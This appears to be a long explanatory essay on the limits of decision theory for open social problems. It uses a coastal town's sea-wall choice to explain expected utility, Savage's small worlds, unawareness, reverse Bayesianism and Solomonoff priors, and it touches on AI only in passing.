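# Whether decision theory can guide open social decisions

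## What decision theory needs and what open social problems lack

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. In its standard form, expected utility theory, the chooser lists the options and their possible outcomes, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. People have long disputed whether this method can guide the decisions of a whole society. The dispute now matters for AI because one proposal is to limit AI systems to technical problems that fit the theory and keep them away from social problems that may not fit it.

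Take a coastal town. The sea is rising, and the council can build a low wall, build a high wall, or buy out the homes at risk. How well each project turns out depends on how far the sea rises. The council's advisers put the net benefits, in millions, as follows:

| | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 90 | 40 | −60 |
| High wall | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Buy-out | 25 | 25 | 25 |

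The rows are the options open to the council, which the technical literature calls "acts". The columns are states, each a complete way the facts outside the council's control might be. Each cell holds an outcome, which is the result of that option in that state. For example, if the council builds a low wall and the sea rises a lot, the outcome is that the council has spent money on the wall and the sea still comes over it.

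The method also needs two kinds of number. A probability measures how likely a state is, from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of all the states sum to 1. A utility measures how good an outcome is by the chooser's own lights. Suppose for now that the council values every million alike, so that the figures in the table can serve as utilities. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of its state and add up the results:

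EU(option) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the option in that state)

Suppose the council gives the small, medium and large rises probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The low wall then scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × (−60) = 60, the high wall 41 and the buy-out 25. The low wall ranks first by 19 points, although it is the only project that can leave the town worse off.

Setting up such a table takes a good deal of judgment. The columns, or states, are sea levels rather than "the homes flood" and "the homes stay dry" because a wall changes the chance of a flood, and the best-known version of the theory works only if the probabilities of the states do not depend on the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. The states have to describe how the smoker's body reacts to tobacco rather than how long the smoker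 lives, because smoking shortens life. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a rival theory in which probabilities may vary with the option. The town can use either theory, because its choice of wall does not affect the sea level.

### Why a weighted sum?

It is not obvious that anyone should choose this way. Why not go by the worst case, or by the likeliest one? The most influential answer comes from theorems that start from preferences and arrive at the numbers afterwards. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered a chooser who ranks lotteries, that is, options whose prizes come with known probabilities. They laid down four axioms for the ranking:

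- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the chooser mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with some third thing.

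Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser ranks lotteries as if by expected utility if and only if the chooser obeys all four axioms. The ranking determines the utilities except for their zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale.

Transitivity is a more compelling axiom than completeness. A well-known argument for transitivity considers someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. This person will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. They end up with what they started with, minus the money they paid. Completeness requires a council to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers think rationality does not require this.

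Lotteries can also be used to measure utility, and here the assumption that every million counts equally starts to matter. Suppose the council can choose between a sure 25 million and a gamble between the best figure in the table (90) and the worst (−60). If every million counts equally, the two offers are equally good when the chance of the 90 is about 0.57, because 25 lies 57% of the way from −60 to 90. A council that dreads the flood might require a chance of 0.8, and then 0.8 is its utility for 25 million on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the same council's answers for 20, 40 and 50 million are 0.77, 0.88 and 0.92. With the same probabilities as before, the high wall now scores 0.881 and the low wall 0.864, so the council's caution alone has reversed the decision.

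Unlike a gambler in a casino, the town is not given its probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this harder case in *The Foundations of Statistics*, published in 1954 and later revised (Savage, 1972). He treats an option as a rule that assigns a consequence to every state, without assuming any probabilities, and sets out axioms for preferences among such options. The most famous is the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat will win, he should buy it now, without knowing who will win. In the formal version of the principle, someone comparing two options should ignore every state in which they give the same result.

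Savage's theory derives probabilities from preferences among bets. If the council would rather stake a prize on a small sea-level rise than on a large one, it must think the small rise more probable. Savage proved that anyone who obeys the full set of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a unique set of probabilities and a utility scale that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. The probabilities are personal, so two people can obey every axiom and still disagree about how probable a large rise is.

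### What the theorems leave open

Both proofs start with a complete set of preferences and derive the numbers from it, but the council wants numbers because it does not yet know what it prefers. It also could not easily supply the preferences that Savage's proof requires, because the chooser must rank every possible way of attaching outcomes to states. If the nine cells of the town's table count as nine different outcomes, there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 such ways, including one that attaches the damage of a large rise to a small rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such options nonsensical and says it is hard to see why a rational person should have preferences about them.

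Neither theorem guarantees that the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a second council, as consistent as the first, gives the three rises probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The low wall then scores 0, the high wall 33 and the buy-out 25, so this council builds the high wall. Both councils satisfy the axioms. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) gives the example of a roulette player who feels lucky. The player may bet consistently on odds that differ from the real ones, and under Savage's axioms those odds are as acceptable as anyone else's. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) gives a more extreme example. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless, and so gives zero probability to its being harmful, can stay certain whatever the medical evidence without violating any axiom.

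The theorems take the lists of states and outcomes as given, so they do not show that the lists are complete either. If the town could also raise its houses on stilts, or if a high wall would deflect the waves onto the next village, the arithmetic above is still correct but the advice may be bad. Savage meant the theory for a "small world", a simplified model with every state and outcome listed.

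Another gap, which matters for any public body, is that the theorems concern a single chooser. Savage remarks that families, corporations and nations sometimes behave like individual people, so the theory may apply to them too. That is sometimes true, but a council whose nine members hold nine different views of the shoreline may have no single ranking to which the axioms could apply.

### Four ways of not knowing

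"Uncertainty" covers several conditions, and they make different trouble for the council.

Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a fair roulette wheel. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson broadens this definition slightly to include cases in which the chooser thinks it suitable to act as if the probabilities were known. Most practical uses of the word rely on this broader definition. A mountaineer may have excellent weather statistics for a region and still wonder how far to trust whoever collected them, or whether they apply to the day of the climb. The same doubts apply to the town's tide records.

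Under ambiguity, the chooser knows the possible states but not their probabilities. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A person who dislikes unknown odds would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet against red than against blue. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies that it is less likely.

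Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values. Gilboa and colleagues describe an American administration that must decide whether to go to war with a country it suspects of building nuclear weapons. The experts disagree about the country's technology and intentions. There is no agreed or objectively justifiable probability that it will have a working weapon within a year, and nobody can establish one by counting, as they could with the balls in the urn. The right decision may depend on whether that probability is 20% or 90%.

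Unawareness is the failure to conceive of some option, state or outcome at all. Binmore notes that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for not exploring the possibility that a photon might be in two places at once. Newton had not conceived of that possibility, so he could not have assigned it any probability, even a low one.

Writers use "uncertainty" in different senses. Many economists follow Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk from "uncertainty", meaning any choice without given probabilities. The computer scientists Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reserve "uncertainty" for ill-defined situations in which the future states and consequences are neither known nor knowable. An argument about "uncertainty" in Knight's sense may therefore concern only a problem like Ellsberg's urn, where the possible outcomes are known but not all of their probabilities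 are.

### What makes a social problem open

In a closed problem, the chooser can list the options, states, outcomes and standard of success beforehand. In an open problem, at least one of those lists is incomplete or in dispute. The classic account of open problems, Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), comes from city planning and calls them "wicked problems", meaning vicious or tricky, not evil. In the blog post *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, Levine, a scholar who teaches the paper to policy students, explains its ten marks of wickedness in plain words. Three of them cause most of the problems with the town's table.

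Wicked problems have no definitive formulation. The town's problem could be that the sea floods homes, that poor families live on the low ground because it is cheap, or that the town is losing its taxpayers and will lose more if it buys them out. Each description suggests different options, and someone who holds the second may find that none of the three rows addresses the problem. Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, so planners can never declare the matter finished. The sea will keep rising after the last year in the advisers' spreadsheet, so the 90 million for a low wall under a small rise depends on where somebody decided to stop counting. Finally, every trial has consequences. Engineers can test a model wall in a wave tank, but the council cannot buy out a neighbourhood to see how the town manages without it and then restore it.

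Some of the other marks of a wicked problem are weaker evidence that a problem is open. Rittel and Webber hold that every wicked problem is unique, so planners cannot generalise from past cases. But every house fire is also unique, and insurers manage well enough by grouping fires that are alike in relevant ways. Other towns have built walls, and how much their experience helps is an empirical question that uniqueness alone does not settle. Irreversibility is also weak evidence, because many engineering decisions are irreversible but closed in every other way. The town's problem is open because its lists are incomplete and people disagree about what would count as success.

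Rittel and Webber concluded that it makes no sense to talk of optimal solutions to social problems unless one first imposes severe qualifications. The town's table imposes them by limiting the problem to three projects, three sea levels, one currency and one cut-off date. Given those limits and the council's probabilities, the low wall is optimal. But most of the deciding took place while the advisers were drawing up the table. Benk and Sokol, drawing on older research into decision quality, make the same point about software that advises people: once someone has supplied the structure and the states, the choice is nearly trivial.

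In 1973, Rittel and Webber criticized the hope for a planning system that would continuously search out goals, forecast changes, simulate alternatives and correct its own errors. They judged such a system unattainable and doubted that it was even desirable. Levine notes that many people now imagine AI working this way.

### Three claims that critics run together

Critics of decision theory in public life tend to conflate the claims that people do not follow it, that they should not follow it, and that they cannot apply it. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

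There is good evidence that people's actual choices do not follow the theory. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test in the early 1950s. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many now choose the larger prize. The two problems differ only in that 66 of the tickets pay $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option one picks. Under the independence axiom, those tickets should not affect the choice, so no assignment of utilities fits both choices.

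Savage did not think that people's violations of the axiom showed it was wrong. Binmore recounts that Savage's own answers to Allais were inconsistent, and that Savage revised them after learning this. Savage offered the axioms mainly as a standard for checking one's own decisions, and regarded a violation much like a mistake in logic. Evidence that people violate such a standard cannot by itself refute it.

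The claim that people should not follow the theory needs an argument about what is reasonable, and Gilboa and colleagues give one using the example of a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the rates. Whatever the official decides, some babies will die and the official will have to face their parents. Gilboa and colleagues argue that it would not be rational to make up probabilities just to satisfy Savage's axioms and then act as if they were known. They suggest falling back on a default or preparing for the worst case, but admit that neither is perfectly rational. Worst-case reasoning, for example, violates the sure-thing principle. Their objection applies only to probabilities without grounds, so it doesn't weaken the case for expected utility when the official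 has good trial data.

A person can accept every axiom and still hold that nobody can apply the theory to a given decision. This second claim is about resources and knowledge, and it has to be argued for each input in each case. The town's council may be able to list the wall heights its budget allows, but not what a buy-out would do to the school, the harbour and the price of the remaining houses. The remedy depends on which input is missing. If it is a probability, the council can look for a better forecast or for a rule that doesn't use probabilities. Neither will help if the missing input is a fourth row that nobody has thought of.

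## Outcomes and options that nobody has listed

A state (a column) can be missing from the town's table as easily as an option (a row). Suppose the council gives the three rises in sea level equal weight. The high wall then scores (40 + 50 + 20) / 3 = 36.7, the buy-out 25 and the low wall 23.3, so the council builds the high wall. But nobody has considered heavy rain, after which river water runs through the town to the sea. A wall would trap that water among the houses. In this fourth state, the low wall scores −40, the high wall −100 and the buy-out 25.

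Let p be the probability of trapped river water, and let the three rises share the rest equally. The high wall now scores 36.7 × (1 − p) − 100p, while the buy-out still scores 25, so the buy-out is better once p exceeds about 8.5%. In general, the tipping point is L / (L + G), where L is the leading option's lead over its rival in the listed states and G is how far it falls behind that rival in the missing state. Here L is 11.7 and G is 125. A council that gives the rises probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 prefers the low wall before trapped water is considered, and p would have to reach 35% before the buy-out became the better choice.

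Some omissions are harmless. If an earthquake would do the town the same harm whichever project the council chose, then by the sure-thing principle, the council can leave earthquakes out.

The list of states can also settle a decision before anyone mentions a probability. If the advisers had left out the large rise, the high wall would have beaten the buy-out in both remaining columns, and the council could have ruled out the buy-out. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe this error and its opposite, in which a list padded with far-fetched states keeps bad options from being ruled out. They suggest that intelligence is largely the ability to draw up a realistic list, but admit that this only moves the vagueness from the word "intelligent" to the word "realistic".

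### Savage's small worlds

Savage introduces his tables with an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and the cook must choose whether to break a sixth, possibly rotten, into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook doesn't know whether one bad egg spoils the whole omelet, the table needs four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. If a ruined omelet leads to a further choice between toast and a restaurant, each row should be a whole plan, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

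Both repairs work in principle, but they make the table grow quickly. Twenty yes-or-no doubts about the town's projects would split each column into about a million. If the council could choose again among three responses after seeing how far the sea had risen, it would have 81 plans to compare. A second review of the same kind would raise that to about 1.6 million.

Savage describes the choice with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" means settling on a complete plan now, with a response to everything that might happen, while "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving later choices for later. Taken to its limit, the first proverb means choosing one policy for the rest of your life, in every detail. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it. He adds that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way.

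Savage says that looking before leaping is preposterous "if carried to extremes", and then defends it as the proper subject of his book. This is a narrower claim than the one Binmore attributes to him, that it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Someone who takes decisions one at a time still looks before each leap, but within a world they have artificially made small enough to look over. On this reading, every practical use of the theory takes place in a small world that somebody has cut out of a larger one, and how they made the cut matters a great deal.

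### Binmore's argument

Binmore's case against using decision theory everywhere starts from the question of where a consistent set of probabilities comes from. In his account, a person making a decision begins with gut feelings. She imagines each way events might unfold and asks herself what she would believe after living through it. Her answers will usually clash, so she adjusts them, giving more weight to those she trusts more, until they are consistent. Only then can she summarise them all in one prior, meaning the probabilities she holds before new evidence arrives. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is then mechanical, because she has already considered every piece of evidence that could turn up.

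In a large world, nobody can examine every possible future, so the chooser will study the likely ones closely and the remote ones barely or not at all. When one of the neglected futures occurs, she has good reason to rethink her beliefs from the beginning, and the new ones may differ from those Bayes' rule would have produced. Binmore concludes that the rule has no special authority after such a surprise. He compares economists who apply it everywhere to people who measure large triangles on the earth's surface and insist that the angles must sum to 180 degrees.

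Binmore accepts a statistician's use of a prior when similar priors have worked in similar cases, and that defence covers much of insurance and engineering. His argument is against a prior whose only merit is consistency, when nobody has done the work that would make consistency worth having.

*Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before you leap. By that test chess is a large world, as Savage's remark implies. Yet Binmore also says that a game is a small world almost by definition. That statement relies on a different test, which is whether a complete list of possibilities exists in principle. Chess passes it because the rules determine every possible position, even though no player can work through them all. The town's council has the further problem that no set of rules generates its list of options and outcomes.

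Some technical problems are small worlds and others are large worlds, so the distinction does not separate technical problems from social ones. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds*, give designing a tin can as a small-world problem, because a designer can use geometry to find the shape that holds twelve ounces of soup with the least metal. Their example of a large world is an aircraft's flight control system, which has to cope with operating conditions too complex and uncertain for anyone to list.

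Savage tried to supply a test himself. He imagines Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. The convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm and whether his family stays well. The "outcomes" of a small world are therefore uncertain options in the larger one, and treating them as definite prizes can distort the probabilities without breaking any axiom.

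Suppose a large and a small rise in sea level are equally likely, and an observer infers the council's beliefs from its bets to win a pump. A pump is worth 10 to the town after a large rise and 2 after a small one. The council has more to gain from winning after a large rise, so its bets will imply a probability of (0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2), or 83%, for the large rise. The bets are consistent, but the inferred probability is wrong. Savage derived the general formula and found no way to check for this error without also describing the larger world. He thought the danger remote in practice, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

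### When a limited model is good enough

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, compare a chooser who is aware of only some facts and options with one who is aware of them all. They prove that two conditions are enough for the best choice in the limited model to be part of the best plan in the full one.

- Separable utility: the full result splits into a part the chooser has considered and a part the chooser has not. The unconsidered part depends only on unconsidered facts and unconsidered choices. The utilities of the two parts, u₁ and u₂, combine as u = u₁ + u₂ + k·u₁·u₂ for some constant k, with 1 + k·u₁ and 1 + k·u₂ always positive.
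- Independent beliefs: the facts the chooser has considered are statistically independent of the rest.

If k is not zero, the proof rewrites the formula for u as 1 + ku = (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂). When the two sets of facts are independent, the expected value of this product is the product of the expected values, so the chooser can make the best choice for the first factor without knowing anything about the second. If k is zero, u is the sum of the two utilities, and the chooser doesn't need independence.

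The council might not know that the roof of the town library is rotting. The repair will cost the same whichever wall the council builds. If the council values every million alike, k is zero and the roof cannot affect the choice of wall. Grant and Quiggin show that a cautious council also meets the first condition if its attitude to a monetary gamble does not change with its wealth. Such a council can ignore the roof only if its collapse is independent of the sea. A storm that could both bring down the roof and raise the water would break the second condition.

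The river does not meet the first condition, because the loss it causes depends on which wall the council builds. Most of the neglected effects that worry critics of public planning also depend on the decision. The council cannot, for example, account for a buy-out's effects on the school or the harbour separately from the buy-out itself. Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent".

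To check the conditions, someone would have to know what the model leaves out. In Grant and Quiggin's framework, a chooser cannot know for certain that they are unaware of something, but can infer it from experience, as a council might after its last three projects all brought surprises. Grant and Quiggin think such a chooser may reasonably supplement expected utility with rules of thumb, such as the precautionary principle. They point out that a rule of thumb can take loose account of many considerations, while formal analysis requires so much work for each one that it usually covers few.

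### Making room for a discovery

One remedy is to add a catch-all state, a column headed "something else", so that the council can reserve some probability for surprises without naming them. If it reserves 10%, the high wall's lead over the buy-out in the listed states shrinks from 11.7 to 10.5 points, and the buy-out wins only if it beats the high wall by more than 105 million, on average, when something else happens. The council can at least discuss whether it would, and might look at how badly earlier surprises hurt walled towns. But the values in the new column are guesses about events that nobody has described, and for someone who counts effects over many centuries, nearly all the value may lie in that column.

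The buy-out's row has a similar weakness. It shows 25 in every listed state, and the river example assumed that the buy-out would also deliver 25 in the unlisted one. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, studies a chooser who suspects that their model omits something. Savage's theory treats an option that yields the same outcome in every state as equivalent to already having that outcome, but Modica's chooser does not, because something unforeseen could interfere. This chooser finds a good outcome that the model predicts less attractive than the same outcome in hand, and a bad one less frightening.

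Modica represents trust in the model as a number between 0 and 1. The lower the trust, the closer each promised value is moved to a neutral point. If the council's trust is 0.8 and its neutral point is 10, a promised value of 25 is worth 10 + 0.8 × (25 − 10) = 22. Modica quotes a letter in which Savage wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that an ultimate analysis of consequences might seem desirable, but "probably it does not exist".

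What should happen to the old probabilities when somebody does think of the river? The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they called reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) sets it out, the old possibilities keep their relative odds. For any two events E and F that the chooser could already describe,

P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F)

The calculation at the start of this section implicitly used the rule by dividing the remaining probability equally among the three rises. The rule does not determine how much probability the council should give to the discovery.

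It also leaves the council to decide whether it has discovered a new state or part of an existing one. If trapped river water is a new state alongside the three rises, with a probability of 10%, each rise drops to 30%. The low wall, high wall and buy-out then score 17, 23 and 25, so the buy-out wins. But the water may back up only when the sea is very high, which would make it part of what the council already meant by a large rise. In that case the small and medium rises keep their third each, and the large rise splits into 10% with trapped water and 23.3% without. Both calculations obey reverse Bayesianism, but the scores are now 25.3, 24.7 and 25, so the low wall wins.

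Critics of the rule look for cases in which a discovery should change the old odds. Suppose the council thinks a large rise is as likely as a small one, mainly because the town's tide gauge has been reading high. A member then wonders whether the pier that holds the gauge is sinking. Nobody has measured the pier, so the council has no new data, but the high readings now have another possible explanation and are weaker evidence for a large rise. It would be strange to keep treating the two rises as equally likely.

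A defender can answer that the case mixes two steps. The council first adds the new possibility and holds the odds fixed, then updates on evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* develops a generalisation with this structure, in which reverse Bayesianism is the special case where the second step changes nothing. The pier is still difficult because the council already knew the readings, and only their bearing on the question changed. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a related puzzle, the "problem of old evidence", in 1980. Reverse Bayesianism therefore seems safe when a discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities, but the chooser has to judge whether it does.

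Karni and Vierø's original rule dealt only with what happens after a discovery, but their later work covers people who expect to make discoveries. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) does this for repeated sampling, such as a naturalist netting fish, each of which may belong to a species never seen before. The naturalist can judge how likely the next fish is to be a new species without being able to say what it will look like.

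In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), Binmore proposes a different way to respond to a surprise. The old probabilities set only upper and lower limits on the probability of a new event, and the chooser uses the midpoint. If a large rise has probability one third, and river water can back up only during some large rises, the probability of a backup is between 0 and one third, so the council would use one sixth. The choice of the midpoint isn't based on anything about the river, and a hydrologist could quickly make a better estimate.

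### Options that exploring might reveal

A missing option does a different kind of harm, because the council may pass up something better than anything on its list. Suppose the town could raise its houses on stilts, with a net benefit of 45, 45 and 30 in the three states. With equal weights, that option scores 40, which is 3.3 points more than the best of the three listed projects. Under expected utility, adding an option never changes the scores or order of the others, though it can under rules based on regret. The council still has to decide how long to keep looking for new options.

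*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) answers this question exactly in one setting. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a standard model of repeated choice. At each step the chooser is in some situation, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to another situation with a probability that depends on the action. The literature calls these situations "states", but they are not Savage's states. Earlier researchers had shown how a chooser who knows all the available actions can learn their effects and eventually choose almost as well as possible. Halpern and colleagues add actions that the chooser doesn't know about and a special "explore" action that may reveal one of them.

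How well exploration works depends on the discovery probability, D(j, t), which is the chance that the t-th attempt at exploring reveals something, given that j actions remain hidden and all earlier attempts have failed. This probability can rise with each failure, as it does for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone and ruling out one spot after another. It can also fall. Someone looking for a proof may grow less hopeful every month, because a long failure suggests that no proof exists. Random tests in a fixed, finite range of actions give a constant chance.

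Whether the chooser can learn to act near-optimally depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …, which adds up the chances of success in the hardest case, with one hidden action. "Near-optimally" means that, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, the long-run average reward comes as close as one likes to the best that the full set of actions allows. If the sum is infinite, the chooser can learn to do this. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee it when a hidden action would beat everything the chooser knows. When there is only one situation, this impossibility result uses the sum for the actual number of hidden actions.

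This is because the chance of still having found nothing is the product of all the failure chances, and this product shrinks to zero only if the discovery chances add up to infinity. The table compares three patterns.

| Chance of discovery on attempt t | Nothing found after 10 attempts | Nothing found after 1,000 attempts | Near-optimal choice learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 90% | 0.004% | Yes |
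| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50% | No |

The last row is an example from Halpern and colleagues. The chooser knows that exactly one better action exists and knows its reward, but has at most an even chance of finding it, however long the search lasts. The expected reward therefore cannot exceed the average of the known action's reward and the hidden one's.

When learning is possible, its speed depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum after T attempts grows at least as fast as the logarithm of T, the learning time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and required accuracy. If the sum grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of T, the learning time is exponential, which quickly becomes impractical for larger problems.

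Halpern and colleagues also give a stopping rule. Under this rule, the chooser explores each situation until the chances of discovery on each attempt add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of situations and δ is the risk of failure the chooser will accept. With one situation, a 1% chance of discovery per attempt and an accepted risk of 5%, the chooser would stop after 439 attempts. The chooser doesn't need to know how many actions are hidden.

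For the town, exploring could mean holding hearings, inviting designs or visiting other ports. The theorem supports the common-sense view that exploring is worthwhile while good ideas keep coming. But it assumes that the chooser knows the chances of discovery, that exploring leaves the situation unchanged, and that there is enough time for early mistakes to become negligible in the long-run average. The council cannot count on any of these. The sea will keep rising during the hearings, and the town will build on its shoreline only once.

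### Can anyone state the possibilities in advance?

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors make the much stronger claim that nobody can list all the possibilities for living things or societies, however long they explore, because no complete list exists.

An engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack open coconuts. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) points out that nobody could deduce the second use from the first. The block has an indefinite number of other uses. Evolution proceeds as existing organs acquire new uses of this kind. Once there were lungfish, for instance, the swim bladder became possible. Because nobody can list the uses, the organs that might evolve can't be listed either.

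The most important point for decision theory in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) is that people cannot construct probabilities over a set of possibilities they do not fully know. The text extends this point to the economy, culture and history. In *Economics for a creative world*, Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2015) argue at length that economic change is "unprestatable" in this sense.

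The premise about uses is plausible, but it does not imply that no list exists. Nobody can deduce one English sentence from another, but a simple program can print every possible English text in order of length. Any use of an engine block that a person could describe will appear somewhere in the output. Halpern and colleagues observe that the possible techniques for proving a theorem form a subset of such a list. *Biocosmology* (2022) does something similar for life by counting the possible configurations of base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA, which number 4ⁿ for a genome n letters long.

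Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, hold that set theory cannot be applied to uses at all. They could correctly reply that a list of texts is not a list of uses, because it doesn't separate descriptions of things that work from nonsense. This is a serious problem for a council that wants a table with values in the cells, but it shows only that the entries are hard to find and evaluate, not that they don't exist.

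An incomplete list of outcomes is an even weaker reason to conclude that no probabilities can be assigned. The council may be able to estimate the probability that some surprise will occur, even though it cannot do so for each particular surprise. Statisticians make similar estimates for unseen species. If a naturalist has netted 100 fish and six belong to species caught only once, a standard estimate puts the chance that the next fish is of an unseen species at about 6%. The method needs repeated draws from a fairly stable population, which a town choosing its shoreline does not have, but it shows that some probabilities can be estimated even when the list is incomplete.

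Kauffman and his co-authors also differ in how strongly they state the claim. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) speaks of a "provable impossibility" of stating biological environments in advance. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) calls evolution "often unprestatable", which allows that people can sometimes state in advance what will evolve. *Biocosmology* says that writing down laws for the development of biological complexity is at least practically impossible, and attributes the stronger claim to "some". When the economist Pavel Pelikan and others criticised the economic version of the claim, Koppl and colleagues replied that chance in the causes of events does not remove unprestatable change. They also described their contribution as showing why "mechanistic" models have limited application.

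That more modest claim is well supported, and it counts against any long-term forecast that assumes a fixed list of goods, jobs or technologies. But the council cannot learn from it how likely an unlisted event is to overturn this particular decision. For many public decisions, such as which boiler to buy for the town hall, the chance is small.

### A prior that leaves nothing out

A radical reply to Kauffman is to put everything on the list from the start. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every pattern that a computer program can generate. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later defined intelligence as average performance across all computable environments, weighted by a prior of this kind. In the simplest version, an environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −K. Each extra bit halves the weight, but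 no computable environment gets zero. The environments can include chance events, as long as a program can compute their probabilities. If the world is computable in this sense, the prior included trapped river water before anybody thought of it, so its discovery requires no special rule.

Kauffman's side would deny that the world is computable in this sense, since Koppl and colleagues say that economic change is non-algorithmic. Even if they are wrong, the reply has drawbacks.

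Dominitz and Manski object to the preference for short programs because they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Part of the preference is unavoidable, since nobody can spread probability equally over an endless list and the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. But this doesn't show that program length is the right way to order the list.

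The length of a program also depends on the programming language. In one language, the shortest program for environment A might take 10 bits and the shortest for B 12, which makes A four times as likely as B. In another language, with a convenient built-in command, B might take 3 bits and A 13, which makes B 1,024 times as likely as A. A theorem shows that, for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. Enough data will therefore outweigh the choice of language. But the fixed number can be large, and if a council must decide now, with a few decades of tide records, its answer may depend mostly on the language.

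Finally, nobody can compute the prior. Finding the shortest program for a pattern requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those may never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs stop. Practical versions therefore search only programs that are short enough and finish soon enough, so they can still leave out outcomes, which is the problem the prior was meant to solve. A program that models the town's drains, river and walls in enough detail to show the flooding may be too long or too slow to be included, and the search would then miss the flooding, as the advisers did.

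## Where the probabilities come from

Even with a complete list of states, the council would need a probability for each one, and changing those probabilities alone can change its choice. The low wall ranked first under one council's probabilities and last under another's. If the probability of a medium rise stays at 0.3, the high wall ranks above the low wall once the probability of a large rise exceeds about 0.25. Some theorists would say that a rational council must already have a probability for a large rise, because a rational chooser has a probability for everything. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued about that claim for a century.

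### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

In a book published in 1921, Frank Knight argued that experience cannot supply probabilities for every business decision. A champagne maker can learn from experience what share of the bottles will burst, and can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory has no such group of similar cases to count. Knight argued that profit is the reward for bearing this second kind of hazard, since nobody can insure against it. He accepted that manufacturers form estimates anyway and act on them.

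The other book was *A Treatise on Probability* by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and thought that many such relations have no numerical value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* explains, he also thought that for some pairs of probabilities, neither is greater and the two are not equal. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga, who opposes this view, quotes Keynes's later remark that on matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

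### What a bet reveals

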